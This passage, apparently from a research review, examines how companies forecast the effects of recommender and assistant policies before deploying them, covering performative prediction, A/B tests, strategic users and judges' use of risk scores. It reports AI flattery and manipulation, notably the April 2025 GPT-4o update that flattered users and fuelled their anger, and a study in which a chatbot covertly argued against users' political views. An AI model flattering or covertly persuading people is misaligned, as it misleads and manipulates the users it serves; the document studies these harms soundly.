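A company that uses logs from its flattering assistant to forecast reliance on its candid one needs all seven assumptions to hold. The same-response assumption fails if people interpret a reply differently once they know what kind of assistant wrote it. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), some participants discounted an assistant's agreement because it seemed like a "yes man", while another took it as a sign that their own argument was strong. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) found that people gave songs they liked lower ratings when a recommender had predicted they would dislike them. A prediction of dislike lowered ratings more when the recommender was right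 80% of the time than when it was right 20% of the time. The company can test the assumption without building anything new by showing people identical replies, telling a random half that the assistant objects to one plan in three, and checking whether the two halves act differently.

Overlap fails gradually as the simulation runs. By the third simulated month, the candid assistant might have objected to one person's plans 20 times. Nobody in the log has that history, so the model extrapolates from people who heard one or two objections. Engineers can measure the distance from each simulated history to the nearest logged one and note when the simulated histories no longer resemble any in the log. If the company has released several versions, it can also fit the model to data from all but one and try to forecast how people responded to the one it left out. Past versions are most useful for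 testing this assumption, but only if they differed in how often they objected.

A user setting that the log doesn't record could be a hidden common cause. Suppose some users had told the flattering assistant to be blunt. If most of its objections went to these users, the model would predict that people take criticism well. To check, the company could make the old assistant object in a small random sample of suitable conversations and compare people's reactions with the model's predictions.

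The candid assistant will also change who uses it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that people who talked to a flattering model said they were more likely to come back than people who talked to a non-flattering one. Suppose 60 of every 100 users don't mind criticism and consult the assistant four times a week, while the other 40 dislike it and consult it twice. If those 40 leave, average use rises from 3.2 to 4 times a week, although the remaining users behave as before. Others might stay but stop asking about family quarrels and ask only for help with spreadsheets. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* had participants talk to unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging assistants and choose one to continue with. A company could do the same with its own users and record what the people who choose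 each version ask about.

Retraining can undo the policy whose effects the company was forecasting. If people give candid replies a thumbs-down and the company trains on these ratings, the assistant may drift back towards flattery within months. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The recommender learned from the behaviour that the campaign produced, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended. Yao and colleagues kept the recommender's parameters fixed during their simulations, reasoning that commercial systems seldom retrain after every interaction. Fixed parameters are a reasonable assumption for one session but not for a six-month forecast.

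Spillovers between users are a separate problem. If the candid assistant gives someone its verdict on a joint business plan, their partner may hear about the verdict and respond to it before opening the app. The company can look for spillovers by giving the new version to whole workplaces or families. It can look for retraining effects by freezing the assistant for one random group while continuing to retrain it for another.

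The link between people's behaviour and their opinions can change even if the behaviour doesn't. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed topics with assistants that flattered to different degrees. On average, they rated the most objective one 3.66 for respect and the most flattering one 4.47, but they exchanged about the same number of messages with both (3.57 and 3.28 per discussion). A company that had learned to treat long conversations as a sign of satisfaction would have missed the difference. People may keep writing to a flattering assistant because they enjoy it and to a candid one because they want to argue. The company could survey a sample of users of each version to check whether the same behaviour goes with the same answers.

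Finally, a model that is accurate for the next visit can be far off after six months. Suppose it predicts that 98% of people will stay from one week to the next, when the true figure is 97%. After 26 weeks it forecasts that 59% will remain, but only 45% do. Some effects, such as a growing preference for the assistant's company over that of friends, may also be too slow to appear in data from a short period. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes a study of repeated use because a single conversation can't show whether effects accumulate. Engineers can fit a model to the first month of an old log and check its forecast for the sixth, but this tests only the long-run effects of the old assistant.

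OpenAI had a problem of this kind with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. In a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use changes over time. The newsletter Interconnects notes that OpenAI's testers sensed something was wrong, although the other scores looked strong. Those scores included results from a small live test, so the short horizon was a problem even with real users.

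### Why optimising against the model finds its errors

So far the new policy has been fixed before anyone consults the model. Carroll and colleagues also use the model to train new policies, which makes errors more harmful. Write the model's score for a policy as

estimated score = true score + error.

If the company picks a policy before estimating its score, the error in the estimate may be positive or negative, but picking the policy with the highest estimated score favours policies with large positive errors.

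Suppose 100 candidate feeds would all get a click rate of 10%, and the model's estimates are off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The highest estimate will be about 15%. With 10,000 candidates it will be nearly 18%, but the chosen feed will still get a click rate of 10%. Reinforcement learning searches over an enormous number of policies, and it can steer simulated people into the situations where the model most overestimates the reward. These are often situations with little data in the log, because there was little to correct the model's errors during fitting.

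In the candid-assistant case, the flattering version objected mainly to terrible plans, and people usually backed down. A model fitted to that log may predict that objections make people follow advice. If the company trains an assistant against the model to maximise how often people follow its advice, the assistant will learn to object to good plans. The simulated users will give in, but real users would argue or leave. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a review of recommenders that act as agents, similarly warns that agents trained in a simulator can overfit to its quirks and do well offline but badly with real people.

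Carroll and colleagues, for example, trained two unpenalised recommenders purely for engagement, one of them on the learned user model. That model predicted that the recommender trained on it would do better, at 6.49 against 5.58, but the other actually scored higher, at 7.49 against 6.40. The penalised pair showed the same reversal on the summed score they were trained to maximise. Two pairs are not much evidence, but both differ in the direction this argument predicts.

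The penalised recommender trained on the model still did well, with a true score of 15.52. One likely reason is that the penalty kept people close to where a random feed would have left them, and the log came from nearly random feeds, so optimisation was less able to take people into situations the log contained little data on. A company whose log came from a feed that had already moved people a long way would get less protection from a penalty based on a random feed.

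Companies can also reduce the problem by fitting a second model to different people's data, which will expose errors that came from chance but not errors the two models share, such as wrongly predicting that people back down when the assistant objects. Hsu and colleagues suggest trusting a simulation less the further the new policy is from those that produced the data. They also point out that overestimates tend to be corrected, because a policy that looks good goes on to a live test, while an underestimate can lead a company to discard a good policy without finding out. They therefore recommend live-testing some policies that look worse in simulation.

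For influence, underestimates are the more dangerous error. A company that uses the model to screen out policies that change people too much may release a harmful policy if the model underestimates its influence, whereas an overestimate will only make the company reject a harmless one. Training a policy to engage people while keeping its estimated influence low makes a harmful release more likely, because it rewards influence that the model fails to detect.

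## The view that a policy's effect must be measured by deploying it

Some researchers conclude that a company has to deploy a policy to measure its effect, because a learned user model can miss some of the policy's influence. The mathematical argument for this view comes from performative prediction, a branch of machine learning that studies models that change the data they predict.

### A log shows one point

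*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops machine learning theory's traditional assumption that data come from a fixed distribution. It uses D(θ) instead, where θ is the set of numbers that define a model, such as the weights in a feed's ranking program, and D(θ) is the distribution of the data that appear once a company deploys that model. For instance, a lender's model may rate an applicant as risky, and the resulting high interest rate makes the applicant more likely to default. D(θ) covers any way in which a model can change its data, including shifts in taste and attempts to game the system. A log collected under one model is a sample from D at a single value of θ.

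Suppose a feed predicts how many minutes a day people will spend on gardening videos and makes room for that many. People watch more when the feed shows more, so a prediction of θ minutes leads to an average of 10 + 0.5θ. The company starts with θ = 0 and finds that people watch 10 minutes anyway. It retrains the model to predict 10, and they watch 15. When the model predicts 15, they watch 17.5, and when it predicts 17.5, they watch 18.75. The predictions approach 20, where prediction and outcome agree.

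At θ = 20 the model is right on average, and retraining doesn't change it. In the log from this period, people watch 20 minutes a day. The feed causes half of that viewing, but the log would look the same if people watched 20 minutes regardless of what the feed predicted.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if, like θ = 20, it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces. They prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

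ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε is the most the data can move per unit change in θ. The strong convexity γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss (the penalty for prediction errors) curves upwards around its lowest point. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when θ or the data change. If the loss is half the squared error, γ and β are both 1. In the gardening example ε is 0.5, so the condition holds and each retraining halves the distance to 20. If people watched 10 + 1.2θ minutes instead, the predictions would go 10, 22, 36.4 and keep rising until people had no more time to watch.

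A stable model need not be the most accurate one. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a smaller error when each is tested on the data its own deployment would produce. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the prediction. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the prediction is 50%, and this chance rises by 1 percentage point for every 5 points added to the prediction. The stable prediction is 75%, which equals the chance of heads it produces. But a prediction of 83% raises the chance of heads to 77% and has a smaller average squared error (0.183 against 0.188), because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

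Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, call this second route to accuracy "steering", as opposed to "learning". A company can improve its predictions by understanding its users (learning) or by making them more predictable (steering), and its accuracy after release doesn't show which it has done. Retraining won't necessarily find a good model either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the largest error after deployment.

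A company that knows an upper limit on ε can at least bound the effect of a model it hasn't deployed. Suppose it has deployed only θ = 10, people watched an average of 15 minutes, and it knows that ε is at most 0.5. Average watch time must be between 14 and 16 minutes at θ = 12, but could be anywhere between 5 and 25 at θ = 30. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe search methods that use such bounds to rule out bad models without deploying them. But the company can't determine ε from one model's log, so it has to get the limit from other deployments or assume it.

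The basic theory also assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever the company deploys it, which is doubtful for people who get bored or form habits. Its goal differs slightly from forecasting influence. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field as a search for algorithms whose models work well on the data that deploying them produces. A company could find such a model by deploying models repeatedly and still not know how much it had changed anyone.

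### What past predictions can reveal

The gardening company deployed several models on its way to a prediction of 20. If it kept records, it knows that predictions of 0, 10 and 15 led to averages of 10, 15 and 17.5. These points lie on a line, which correctly predicts the average response to models the company never deployed, provided nothing else changed. If spring arrived between the first and third releases, part of the rise might be seasonal.

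Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask when the records of a single model are enough to predict the effects of another. They consider cases where a prediction about a person affects that person's outcome but not the features used to make the prediction. The company wants to know what the average outcome for people with features *x* would have been if it had made a different prediction about them. To estimate this, it fits a second model that predicts outcomes from both the features and the original prediction.

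This generally fails if the original model always makes the same prediction for the same features. Suppose a lender's predicted risk is exactly proportional to an applicant's debts. Applicants with large debts default more often, but they also all paid high interest rates, so a researcher cannot tell from the records how much each cause contributed. Similarly, the old feed's log gave only the sum *a* + 0.5*k*.

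Three kinds of variation can solve the problem. One is random noise, which the lender adds to its predictions so that similar applicants get different rates and the lender can compare those applicants. If the noise is small, the lender can forecast results only for models whose predictions are close to the old ones.

The predictions can also follow a more complicated pattern than people's underlying behaviour. If the default rate would rise in a straight line with debt without the predictions' influence, but the predictions curve upwards, any matching curve in the default rate must be caused by the predictions.

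If the lender charges a higher rate above a certain score, it can also estimate the rate's effect by comparing applicants just above and just below that cut-off. These applicants are nearly alike, so a jump in defaults at the cut-off is an effect of the higher rate. To apply the result to applicants far from the cut-off, the lender has to assume that a higher rate raises everyone's risk of default by the same amount. The method based on curvature needs a similar assumption.

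All three methods require the company to have recorded its predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested them on census data with added artificial effects of prediction. The second model's forecasts carried over to a new predictor when the data had the right variation, but otherwise including the old predictions made the forecasts worse. In their basic model, the error from ignoring performativity grows with the square of the difference between the old and new predictions. The researchers recommend using such forecasts for small updates rather than large ones.

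They also assume that people respond to the prediction made about them and not to the model behind it, which isn't true of strategic users.

### What a small trial leaves out

A live trial, or A/B test, compares random groups of users on the old and new policies. The company usually wants to know what would happen if everyone switched to the new one. The trial measures this only if one person's outcome doesn't depend on which policy other people get.

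Deploying a policy on a small scale can fail to show what it would do on a large one. If an app tells 1% of drivers about a clear back road, they get home sooner, but the road fills up if the app tells everyone. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner similarly note that the forecasts of a service used by millions of drivers can change traffic patterns, while those of a small competitor have less effect. By the same logic, a trial of a candid assistant in a few thousand households cannot show what happens when a whole profession starts getting franker advice.

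People in a trial can affect each other even if they never meet, because the two versions being compared often learn from the same data. Jeunen (2023), in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, simulated five methods that learn which of 11 items people like, with true click rates from 5% to 15%. Some methods nearly always show the item with the best record so far, while others deliberately try alternatives. When all five learned from shared data, the methods that never experimented were among the best, because they benefited from the others' experiments without losing clicks to their own. When each learned only from its own data, as it would after a full release, the best method was one that experiments, and another that experiments rose from worst to second.

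The simulation is deliberately simple, and Jeunen expects the problem to be milder when the versions are more alike. But there is evidence that shared data affected a real trial. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) analysed a test on a large recommender in which some countries got a version that boosted recent content. People in countries that kept the old version also engaged more with the boosted content if their country's viewing had overlapped heavily with that of the treated countries.

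One remedy is to train each version only on its own users' data. Brennan and colleagues point out that this leaves both versions with less data than they would have after a full release, and may harm one more than the other. Assigning each cluster of similar users to one version reduces the sharing of data between versions without discarding any, if the company can find good clusters.

Often the company needs to know only which version is better. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, show that when the versions share data, a trial can pick the worse one if that version experiments too little, but still picks the better one if the worse version experiments too much. They suggest gradually giving the apparent winner more users. If overall performance falls as its share grows, the trial probably picked the wrong version.

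### The GPT-4o update

A trial can also miss an effect that the company doesn't measure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which mostly looked good, and a trial with a small number of users. The trial tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use, and the users seemed to like the model. OpenAI trusted these results over the doubts of some expert testers and completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

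OpenAI's first statement emphasized short-term feedback, which suggests that a longer trial would have helped. A longer trial may not have been enough, though, since the full release exposed the problem within about three days. OpenAI's later account focuses more on what the company measured. None of the tests it required before a release covered sycophancy, and the live trial didn't track sycophancy in enough detail.

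The ratings were also a poor check on this update because OpenAI had added them as a reward in the model's training and then judged the model partly by the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to earn approval through flattery would probably do well in such a trial, however long it ran.

OpenAI also reports that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. Its early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. So even a good live trial of each change may not predict their combined effect.

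### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Most evidence on how far chatbots can change people's opinions comes from studies that assign people a conversation. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, for instance, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations and found AI more persuasive than world championship debaters and professional canvassers. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether such effects carry over to ordinary use.

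The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other groups used an unmodified version. At the end, one of these other groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against each person's view.

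| Shift towards the side the chatbot argued (95% interval) | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The effects differ tenfold partly because the covert argument often didn't reach people. Velez and colleagues had expected almost everyone to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics news story and suggestions of economic topics to the app, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Adjusting for the people it never reached roughly doubles the estimate, to 0.068, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

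The argument also took a different form. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that mentioned basic income totalled 54 words, within a discussion of something else. In a typical open conversation, they totalled 212.

Timing probably explains some of the rest. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while a covert argument might have been weeks old. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the adjusted estimate was 0.14. Velez and colleagues caution against reading this as causal, because people's own behaviour determined who was in that group. But in a separate test, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. These conversations shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later.

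A forecast that multiplied the effect of one open conversation by the number of conversations that mentioned basic income would have been about 20 to 30 times too large. People whose chatbot argued for basic income averaged 3.0 such conversations, and those whose chatbot argued against it averaged 1.8. Velez and colleagues also used replay on people's earlier conversations to predict who would hear the argument most. Replay predicted how often the chatbot would argue, but it was little help in predicting how people would respond. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions changed no more.

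The result supports the case for measuring effects in real use, but it doesn't mean estimates from single conversations are always too high. The chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, whereas an assistant can be flattering or candid in nearly all of them, whatever the topic. This repeated exposure might make the effect larger than a single conversation suggests. The experiment also tested one restrained instruction on one issue, among people who were paid to use the chatbot and knew they were in a study.

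Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasion seen in studies has not appeared in the real world. That is evidence against very large effects, but small ones would be easy to miss. Even in the experiment, seven weekly surveys, each of more than 2,300 people, showed no significant effect of the covert argument.

People with the covert version rated it as slightly more biased and said they were less willing to keep using it. But they sent about as many messages as the others, so a company that tracked only use would have seen no difference.

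### When the harm cannot be tried first

One objection to measuring effects by deployment is that people must suffer a harm before anyone can measure it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that a lender that randomised its predictions would assign interest rates at random to see who defaults, which regulation may forbid. Testing whether an assistant makes lonely people more isolated raises a similar problem.

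The usual reply is staged release, which technology companies routinely use to manage risk. A company gives the new policy to a few people and expands it only if nothing goes wrong. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would sometimes let volunteers test new versions early. It also committed to blocking a release over concerns it can't quantify, even when the live trial looks good.

Staged release works best for harms that are common, quick and reversible. Suppose an assistant pushes one user in 10,000 into a serious crisis. A first stage of 1,000 people has a 90% chance of including no such case. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and at that rate 50,000 of them would be harmed. People who volunteer for an early stage may also be more confident with the technology than the people most at risk. Detecting a harm that takes six months to develop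 requires a stage of at least six months, which is longer than the interval between many model releases. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, but it couldn't undo decisions people had already made on the new version's advice.

A series of small stages can also hide a large total effect. In the gardening example, successive retrainings raised viewing by 5 minutes, then 2.5, then 1.25. Each step looked less important than the one before, but viewing doubled overall. A company can measure the total effect by keeping a random group on the original policy and comparing every later version with that group, though the people in it miss any improvements.

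The company also needs a forecast before the first stage, to decide whether the risk is acceptable and what to measure. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that D(θ) becomes visible only after deployment, but they still see a use for models of it. They cite work by Licong Lin and Tijana Zrnic showing that when data are scarce, even a somewhat wrong model of how people respond can lead to better choices than trial and error alone. The number of deployments that trial and error needs grows very quickly with the number of parameters in θ.

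## Do people respond to the policy itself or only to what it shows them

People may respond to a system's policy or only to what the system shows them, and this partly determines whether a rough model of their responses is good enough. To distinguish the two, researchers have to change what people believe about a system while showing them the same things.

### The same songs with a different explanation

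Cen and colleagues did this with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or produced extreme results. Each person had two five-minute listening sessions, with buttons to like, dislike, skip or restart a song. Only the explanations varied; the player picked every song at random, so nothing people did in these sessions affected what they heard next.

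At the start, the researchers told a random half of the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music at the end, and told the other half that the study was about what music people in general like. Everyone then had a warm-up session, with instructions to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora. Before the second session, one randomly chosen group read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes. Another read that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song, and the rest got no such information.

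People who thought likes and dislikes counted gave an average of 11.7 of them in the second session, while people who thought listening time counted gave 6.4. The paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9, but these averages imply 1.8. Compared with no information, the message about likes increased the number of likes and dislikes by 2.9, and the message about listening time reduced it by 3.0. A behaviour model fitted to either group would be badly wrong about the other, even though both heard songs from the same pool.

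The promise of recommendations changed more kinds of behaviour. It led people to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skip 3.0 more songs within five seconds, and click 6.9 more times on the player's other controls. They also spent less time on each song, apparently giving up some listening to tell the algorithm more, as strategic users would. People who used music recommenders more than once a week, and so had more to gain, gave 4.7 extra likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 for the rest.

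Information about what the algorithm tracked had no significant effect on how long people listened to a song on average, or on how often they skipped quickly. Listening time may carry over to a new policy better than likes do, because people listen to a song largely for its own sake but use a "like" mainly as a message to the system. However, listening time did change when people expected recommendations.

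### Whether people were trying to please the researchers

Cen and colleagues argue that participants can't have changed their behaviour mainly to please the researchers, for example by pressing the like button more often after reading that likes matter. Each person saw only one description of the study's purpose, so they had little chance of guessing what the researchers were comparing it with. The description didn't explain how the algorithm worked, yet it changed how often people clicked on controls that no instructions had mentioned. People who read about listening time also gave fewer likes and dislikes, though their instructions didn't mention those buttons.

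The researchers add that the promise of recommendations affected people differently by age. Participants under 35 made 5.6 more quick skips, while older participants made only 1.3 more and mostly used the other buttons more instead. Everyone read the same descriptions, so a wish to please the researchers should have affected both age groups in much the same way. This argument is weaker than the others because only the difference in skipping was statistically significant, and younger people may have their own ideas about what pleases a researcher.

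Cen and colleagues found no clear sign that information about what the algorithm tracks matters more to people who expect recommendations. This fits the strategic account poorly, because people who expect no recommendations gain nothing by steering the algorithm. Cen and colleagues suggest that people bring habits from real platforms, where they assume that likes count most. Willingness to follow instructions would also explain the result, so people's response to the promise of recommendations is better evidence of planning than their response to the information about likes.

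The researchers also asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms elsewhere or "hide" things from them. About 47% clearly described doing so, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough because ChatGPT classified the answers, and the share it counted as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across ten separate sessions. The question also gave examples of the behaviour, which may have prompted some people to say yes. Many answers were specific, though. One person withheld a thumbs-up from songs they liked to avoid a feed full of similar artists, much as Tom does with cat videos. Others used private browsing, or kept several accounts so that a friend's link wouldn't affect their recommendations.

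Other studies also describe people managing their feeds. According to *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), they act on "folk theories" about how the algorithm works, which may be wrong. In a survey of 100 people for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), a majority had acted strategically to shape their own recommendations, and 32 had clicked on or avoided something to influence what other people would see. One ignored a post hoping the platform would show it to fewer people, though a behaviour model would treat this as a lack of interest.

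### What strategic users do to old logs

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) works out the consequences in a mathematical model. A company commits to an algorithm, and a user who knows exactly how it works chooses the rule for responding that serves them best in the long run. This can help the company if the algorithm stays the same and the user's interests are close enough to the company's. For example, someone who wants variety can skip a cat video, which helps the feed choose what to show next.

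The same skip misleads the company about what that person would do on a different feed. Considering a wider range of user models normally improves a company's predictions, but Cen, Ilyas and Mądry give an example in which it leaves the company worse off because the user is strategic. In their model, these difficulties disappear if the user isn't strategic.

A company that no longer trusts likes might track behaviour that people aren't managing, such as how fast they scroll, but this works only until people find out and start managing that too. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry would rather remove people's reason for managing their behaviour, for instance by offering several algorithms or better ways to give feedback. Someone with a separate feed for cats could click on a cat video without worrying about how it would affect their other recommendations. Data from such a system should carry over better to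 new systems, though probably only to those that people trust as much.

### Changes that nobody explains

Few companies explain in detail how their feeds work, and Cen and colleagues acknowledge that people on real platforms learn from repeated use instead of instructions. Participants in their experiment used a music player for ten minutes, which left little time to learn this way. The experiment is good evidence that beliefs about an algorithm affect behaviour, but it can't show whether, or how quickly, people would notice an unannounced change.

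Older research on Google's search adverts is more informative on this question. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) wanted to measure "ads blindness", in which people learn to ignore adverts, and its opposite, "sightedness". A long A/B test alone doesn't separate this learning from the immediate effect of showing different adverts, which is usually larger and changes with the seasons and with other updates to the system.

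They solved this by comparing people who were seeing the same kind of adverts now but had seen different ones before. After the test, they put both groups back on the old policy and looked for any remaining difference in clicks. To follow the learning during the test, they also gave the new policy to a fresh random sample of other users each day, for that day only, and compared this sample with the people who had been on the new policy all along. Any difference between the two groups had to come from past experience.

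Hohnhold and colleagues plotted the results for ten changes to the number or ranking of adverts. People's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly, and about the same learning rate fitted all ten changes. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the full paper on this work, attributes the change in clicking to the quality of the adverts people had already seen or clicked on, including the pages those adverts led to. In a hypothetical case where people complete half of the remaining adjustment every 30 days, a one-week test would measure about 15% of the eventual change, and a three-month study about 88%.

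So people respond to more than the advert in front of them, even when nobody has told them anything. This could still count as a response to *h*, if *h* records the quality of every advert a person has seen for months. The probability of a click might then be the same under both policies, but few behaviour models keep such a long record. Hohnhold and colleagues could predict the learned change from advert quality for a fairly wide range of changes to the adverts, but found changes to the page's interface much harder to model. Partly because of these studies, Google cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

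That work is more than ten years old, and a newer experiment suggests that people can also be quite indifferent to advertising. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) studied 1,810 Facebook users who installed a browser extension. Hiding 82% of the adverts increased the time people spent on Facebook by only 6%. Time spent is a different measure from clicks on adverts, so the two findings are compatible. But the small effect suggests that even an obvious change may not alter the behaviour a company wants to forecast.

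### New models and old prompts

People adapt to generative models too. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2023 experiment in which 1,893 people wrote descriptions to reproduce a target picture using DALL-E 2 or DALL-E 3. Each person made at least ten tries, and the best fifth earned a bonus. The researchers assigned the models at random and didn't tell people which one they had.

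DALL-E 3's pictures were closer to the target than DALL-E 2's by 0.0164 on a standard similarity measure, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. People using DALL-E 3 also wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average, and the gap widened as they went on. To find out how much the longer prompts mattered, Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. That improved similarity by 0.0084, or 51% of the total gain. The rest came from people writing different prompts after seeing what the newer model could do.

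A company that had used old prompts to forecast the benefit of the upgrade would therefore have predicted only about half of it. But the p-value for the contribution of the new prompts is 0.024, which implies a 95% interval of very roughly 0.001 to 0.015, so the new prompts could account for anything from a small part of the gain to most of it.

These people knew nothing about the model except what it drew, so they were responding to its images and not to a description of it. The forecast from old prompts would still have been wrong, because the better model produced histories that were rare under the old one. Few DALL-E 2 users had just watched the system follow a detailed instruction faithfully. Even if people respond only to what they see, a better system will change what they see and therefore what they do next.

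It is also hard to predict the direction in which people will adapt. Jahani and colleagues suppose that a person of skill *s* who puts effort *x* into a prompt gets a result of quality 1 − exp(−θ*sx*) from a model of capability θ, and that each unit of effort costs *k*. The best effort is then

*x* = ln(θ*s*/*k*) / (θ*s*).

They describe this effort as rising with capability, but in their formula it rises and then falls. If *s* is 1 and *k* is 0.1, the best effort is 3.5 at a capability of 0.2, 3.7 at 0.25 and 2.3 at 1. Once a model can handle almost any prompt, people can write less. The longer prompts of 2023 are therefore no reason to expect prompts to keep growing with each new model.

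Recent studies of chatbots in ordinary use give mixed results. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) compared 246 people's last few sessions with GPT-3.5 to their first few with GPT-4. The variety of their phrasing changed significantly, and the paper suggests that a new model may start people exploring again. But these people had chosen to try the new model, so they may have been keener to experiment than people who get an upgrade automatically.

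*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found only small changes in five aspects of people's behaviour as they gained experience with Microsoft's Bing Copilot or WildChat, a chatbot interface. On Copilot, these changes were much smaller than the differences between heavy and light users, which were present from their first conversations. This is encouraging for fitted models, because logs record stable differences between people well. But gradual change with experience is different from a reaction to a particular release. People may also hear about a release before they use it, and *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) accounts for this by letting prompts depend on platform announcements and advice from others as well as on past conversations.

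### Judges who receive a risk score

Human responses matter most to a forecast when a system only advises and a person decides. American judges choose which defendants to release before trial, and some courts give them an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit another crime. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues forecast that courts basing release decisions on such estimates could greatly reduce misconduct by released defendants without jailing more people, or jail far fewer people with no more misconduct.

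Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined a 2011 Kentucky law that required judges to consider risk scores. Judges changed how they set bail, but they released only slightly more people, and even this increase faded as they returned to their old habits. The forecast of what an algorithm could achieve assumed that courts would follow it. A state that used that forecast to predict the effect of giving judges a score would have been far too optimistic, because the judges were free to ignore the score. Kentucky used a different tool in a different place, so its results don't refute the forecast itself.

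The way a system presents its output can matter as well. In an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, the economist Alex Albright points out that algorithms can influence decisions through recommendations as well as predictions. Albright studied a change in Kentucky that altered the recommendations judges received but not the predictions, and found that the recommendations had their own effect. One possible reason is that a judge's mistakes are visible only when the judge is lenient, since nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. A recommendation to release someone may therefore protect the judge from some of the blame if the release goes badly. A model of how judges respond to risk scores could miss this effect entirely if the recommendation had never varied in its data.

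### Which changes are likely to shift responses

People are most likely to respond differently to the same item if their beliefs about the system change and the difference matters to them. An announcement can change beliefs at once, and in the music experiment a short message was enough. Visible changes, such as an assistant starting to disagree with people, probably act almost as quickly. Otherwise people have to learn from experience, which with search adverts happened gradually and only when the change lasted long enough.

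A small, unannounced update to a feed's ranking is therefore unlikely to invalidate a forecast for the next few weeks, provided the log covers what the new feed will show. The forecast becomes less reliable over months if the update makes the feed steadily better or worse. Responses to the candid assistant are much harder to predict, because the company would probably announce it, people would meet its objections within a few conversations, and its advice concerns their money and families.

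A shift in people's responses may not last. In Kentucky, most of the change in judges' behaviour wore off, even though the judges knew about the scores, the decisions were serious and the law stayed in force. People may react to an announcement and then return to old habits that suit them well enough. Data from the first weeks after a well-publicised release can therefore overstate its lasting effect.

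## Do models built on theory carry over to new policies better than flexible ones

Even when people respond only to what a system shows them, a new policy will show them things the log doesn't cover, so the forecast depends on how the model extrapolates. A structural model extrapolates from its theory, while a flexible model extends whatever pattern best fitted the old data. Economists have compared the two using real experiments, mostly on subsidies and gambles.

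### Holding back the treated group

In the cleanest test, a government offers a programme to a random group of people and withholds it from the rest. Researchers fit a model only to people without the programme, forecast how those offered it will behave, and compare the forecast with their actual behaviour. Todd and Wolpin point out in their 2023 review that, because random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, a bad forecast must be due to the model.

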